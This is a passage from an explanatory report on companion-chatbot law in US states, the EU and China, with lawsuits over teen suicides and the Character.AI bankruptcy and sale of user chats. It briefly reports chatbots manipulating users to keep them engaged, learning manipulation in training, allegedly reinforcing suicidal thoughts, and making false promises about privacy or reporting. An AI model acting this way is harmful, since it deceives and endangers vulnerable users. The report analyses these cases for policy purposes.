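The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity, research or technical help. It also exempts some video game characters, and smart speakers that don't sustain a relationship. JCOTS reports concerns that the long list of exemptions could leave mainstream chatbots uncovered. Nora's assistant should still be covered, because she uses it for company as well as train times and the first exemption applies to bots used "only" for the listed purposes. But a company might argue that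 its product's main purpose is productivity.

If the law covered Nora's assistant, it would give her little protection. The company would have to maintain and publish a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and refer users at risk to crisis services. It would have to tell her the chatbot isn't human only if a reasonable person could be misled, and Nora knows what she is talking to. The law wouldn't stop the assistant from flattering her or asking her to stay.

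Children get more protection if the company knows they are minors. It must tell them that the chatbot is AI, remind them to take a break at least every three hours and take measures against sexually explicit content. A child who gives a false date of birth may not get these protections. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. According to JCOTS, many advocacy groups withdrew their support for the bill after legislators added exemptions and made other changes at the industry's request.

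### New York

New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Nora's assistant does all three, but the company could argue that it didn't design the product to simulate a relationship.

New York also exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. A company that repositioned its assistant from companion to productivity tool, as Microsoft did with Copilot, could have a stronger claim to the exemption, even if Nora kept using it the same way in the evenings. Marketing alone shouldn't be enough, because the exemption also depends on what the product is primarily designed for.

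If New York's law applies, the company must make reasonable efforts to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. It must also tell users, including adults, that they aren't communicating with a human. This notice is required at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and every three hours if the conversation continues. Nora would get reminders in New York that California doesn't require, though it is uncertain whether they help. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

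### State laws passed in 2026

Sixteen chatbot bills became law in the first seven months of 2026. JCOTS identifies proposals modelled on California's law in seven states, including Washington, Oregon and Colorado. Most of the proposals it reviewed would require crisis procedures and reminders, bar chatbots from posing as licensed medical professionals, and set stricter protections for minors.

Washington's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, restricts manipulation more than California's does. It bars companies from using manipulative techniques to keep minors engaged, such as having a chatbot express loneliness or guilt when a child tries to leave. A companion couldn't tell a child "I exist solely for you" to make them stay. "Before you go", the most effective line in the farewell experiment, is harder to match to Washington's examples because it works by making users curious. These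 limits apply to minors, so they don't protect Nora. The state also requires hourly reminders to minors that the chatbot isn't human. Oregon's law takes effect on the same day and lets users sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

Federal policy partly explains the focus on children. A White House executive order discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but exempted child safety, and JCOTS says several states concentrated on minors for that reason.

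Enforcement may also be weak because terms such as "reasonable efforts" are vague, most states have no technical agency to clarify them, and attorneys general have many other consumer cases. JCOTS recommends that Virginia, which studied two bills in 2026, cover all chatbots and grant exemptions for proven safeguards or built-in limits. For example, a chatbot might qualify if it kept no memory between conversations. Nora's assistant does keep memory, so it wouldn't qualify on that basis, however the company marketed it.

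### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for companion chatbots. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to one they wouldn't otherwise have made. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

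The ban on manipulation applies if distorting people's behaviour is either the objective or the effect, so a regulator needn't prove that the company meant to cause harm. But the word "purposefully" leaves room to argue that the ban doesn't cover manipulation that emerges from training. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines address this by accepting that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback, as the model in the Williams experiments did.

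The requirement of significant harm is a bigger obstacle. Delaying Nora's bedtime by a minute and a half would hardly qualify. A regulator would have a much stronger case if her assistant persuaded her to cut off her daughter or stop taking medicine. National authorities enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Since August 2026, providers of AI systems that interact directly with people have also had to design them so that users know they are dealing with AI. The duty covers general assistants, but it doesn't apply where the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. It is probably obvious to someone who has opened the ChatGPT app, but may not be to someone who answers a phone call from a natural-sounding voice.

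### China

China's interim measures on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services offered to the public that simulate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuous emotional interaction. They don't cover customer service, question-answering or work assistants unless those provide that kind of interaction. The measures probably cover Nora's assistant, because it asks about her feelings every evening.

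China's rules require providers to make clear that the user is dealing with AI, give a reminder to users who have been talking for two hours, respond to crises and make it easy to leave. They also prohibit emotional manipulation and ban virtual partners for minors. The rules come closer than the American laws to treating dependence among adults as a problem in its own right. The Cyberspace Administration of China enforces them with other government agencies.

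| Law | What the definition depends on | Status in December 2026 | Does it cover Nora's assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Ability to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | In force | Very probably |
| New York | Design that simulates a relationship | In force | Probably, unless the efficiency exemption applies |
| EU ban on manipulation | Harmful manipulation by any AI system | In force | Only if it manipulates her and significant harm is likely |
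| EU duty to disclose AI | Direct interaction with people | In force | Yes, unless it is obviously AI |
| China | Continuous, human-like emotional interaction | In force | Probably |

### Proposals in Washington and Brussels

The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would ban minors from using AI companions and require companies to verify users' ages. Neither chamber had passed it by August 2026, according to JCOTS. By then, the House had passed the KIDS Act, a broader online safety bill. It would require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, give minors information about crisis services and remind them to take a break after three hours. Another House bill, the SAFE BOTs Act, would set similar rules for minors but block states from passing laws on the same matters.

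The EU's planned Digital Fairness Act could affect companion chatbots more, because the European Commission intends it to address dark patterns and addictive design. The Commission scheduled its proposal for the end of 2026. The proposal would create no duties until the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a text, which usually takes more than a year.

### Lawsuits over deaths

In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the dedicated companion app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that a manipulative chatbot drew him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*).

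In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. The company sought an immediate appeal, arguing that its users have a right to receive information from AI, according to MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025). Companies might also use this argument to challenge state laws on what chatbots may say.

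In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families, and the court dismissed her case in October. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death.

The best-known case about a general assistant is Raine v. OpenAI. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in California in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT gave him instructions and discouraged him from leaving a sign that might have led his family to intervene. Townhall's *AGs Push OpenAI for Transparency, Child Safety After Tragic Death* takes its details from the parents' complaint, though it opens by stating as fact that a chatbot helped a teenager kill himself. In a November 2025 filing, OpenAI denied causing the death, said Adam had misused ChatGPT and said it had repeatedly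 directed him to help. The Raines asked for a jury trial, and neither account is established unless a court makes findings. By that November, OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits.

### Action by states and the FTC

States have also begun to sue. Kentucky's case against Character Technologies, filed in January 2026, was the first state action against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Kentucky alleges that the company used deceptive, addictive design to hook minors. In May, Pennsylvania's medical board took action over a Character.AI character called Emilie that allegedly presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry".

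Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June, is more directly relevant to general assistants. The state claims that OpenAI's marketing led ordinary consumers to believe ChatGPT had clinical expertise. If a court accepts that argument, a warning in the terms of use may not protect a company whose marketing contradicts it.

As part of its inquiry into companion chatbots, the Federal Trade Commission ordered the companies to supply information, including how many employees work on trust and safety, companion development and user engagement. Those numbers could show a good deal about a company's priorities. But receiving an order doesn't mean that a company broke the law, and the inquiry itself doesn't impose penalties.

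### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing high costs and possible liabilities from lawsuits. It asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of other parties' claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Those assets included users' conversations with characters that had acted as their friends, lovers and therapists.

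State attorneys general say Character.AI held chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the records also included IP addresses and risk scores the company had assigned to some users.

Users had received conflicting assurances about privacy. The company's privacy policy stated, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." But the US Trustee's office, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous" and said it suggested that the company could sell at least some chats. When asked about privacy, the chatbot promised, "I won't share anything from our conversation unless you give the okay" (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of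 Character.AI chats*). It had no power to keep that promise, just as ChatGPT had no power to report Allan Brooks's case when it claimed to have done so.

The wording of the policy matters because US bankruptcy law gives personal data extra protection if the company promised not to transfer it. The company can then sell the data only if the sale is consistent with that promise, or if the judge approves it after a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert, is appointed to advise the court. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) links to an analysis arguing that Character.AI's policy contained no such promise. A company can promise never to sell data and still reserve the right to transfer it with the whole business. For example, OpenAI's promise never to sell users' data to advertisers doesn't by itself rule out such a transfer.

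### The states' conditions

Two days after the bankruptcy filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia set out nine conditions for any buyer. They asked for:

- age checks that don't rely only on a stated date of birth, and limits on minors' open-ended chats
- removal of characters posing as therapists, doctors or lawyers
- crisis safeguards and a privacy programme
- a chance for all users to delete their data before a sale
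- no training on chats beyond what users or parents had validly agreed to.

The states also wanted advertising opt-outs that worked across devices and an end to misleading safety claims. Character.AI had already stopped open-ended chats for users it identified as under 18. The states objected that this was voluntary, so a new owner could reverse it.

The conditions had little effect on the first contracts. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the standard contract the company offered bidders in November contained none of the nine conditions. The first bidder for the app, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, offered $10 million and had existed for one day when the company selected it. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the bidder's proposed agreement didn't require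 it to keep existing privacy protections or limit how it could use the data.

The company tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge would approve the opening bid only if the company disclosed it. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). By then 42 attorneys general were opposing the sale. They argued that state law barred the company from selling minors' chats and other sensitive conversations, and that no buyer could take over the platform without the safeguards that companion-chatbot laws require. The court also ordered a privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data and report before the sale went through, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

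### What the December sale would transfer

On 2 December Character.ai named Smirks and Pangs the winning bidder for its platform, at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said it wasn't selling data to a data buyer. Smirks and Pangs would keep the platform running and receive user information so that people could still reach their characters and chat histories. The deal would exclude under-18s' accounts and data.

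Excluding those accounts is a real concession to the states, but it depends on the company knowing which users are under 18. The states say Character.AI lacked adequate age checks from 2022 to 2025 and probably recorded many minors as adults. A 13-year-old who claimed to be 20 could therefore still have their chats transferred.

The company's argument about continuity also has some force. Many users would be upset to lose a companion, as the withdrawal of GPT-4o showed, and deleting every chat would erase the history they value. But keeping the service running doesn't require giving the new owner a free hand with the data. The announcement says the buyer is "committed" to high privacy standards without naming any binding limit on its use of adults' conversations. Even if the whole price were for the US accounts, it would come to:

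$32 million ÷ 21 million accounts ≈ $1.50 per account

The announced exclusion covers minors' accounts and associated data, but the buyer still gets the AI models, along with the brand and the apps. The company has said it trains the models on users' interactions. Jones points out that deleting a child's chats doesn't necessarily remove what a model learned from them, and that some personal information can be recovered from trained models. The attorneys general cited earlier cases in which the FTC required companies to destroy models as well as data. In 2022, for example, WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo had to destroy any models built with personal information that the Kurbo programme had collected from children under 13.

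The court plans to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete it around 31 December if the judge approves. The judge could attach privacy conditions. The states have asked that everyone get a chance to delete their data first. That condition would be the most useful for adults, because their chats would otherwise move with their accounts.
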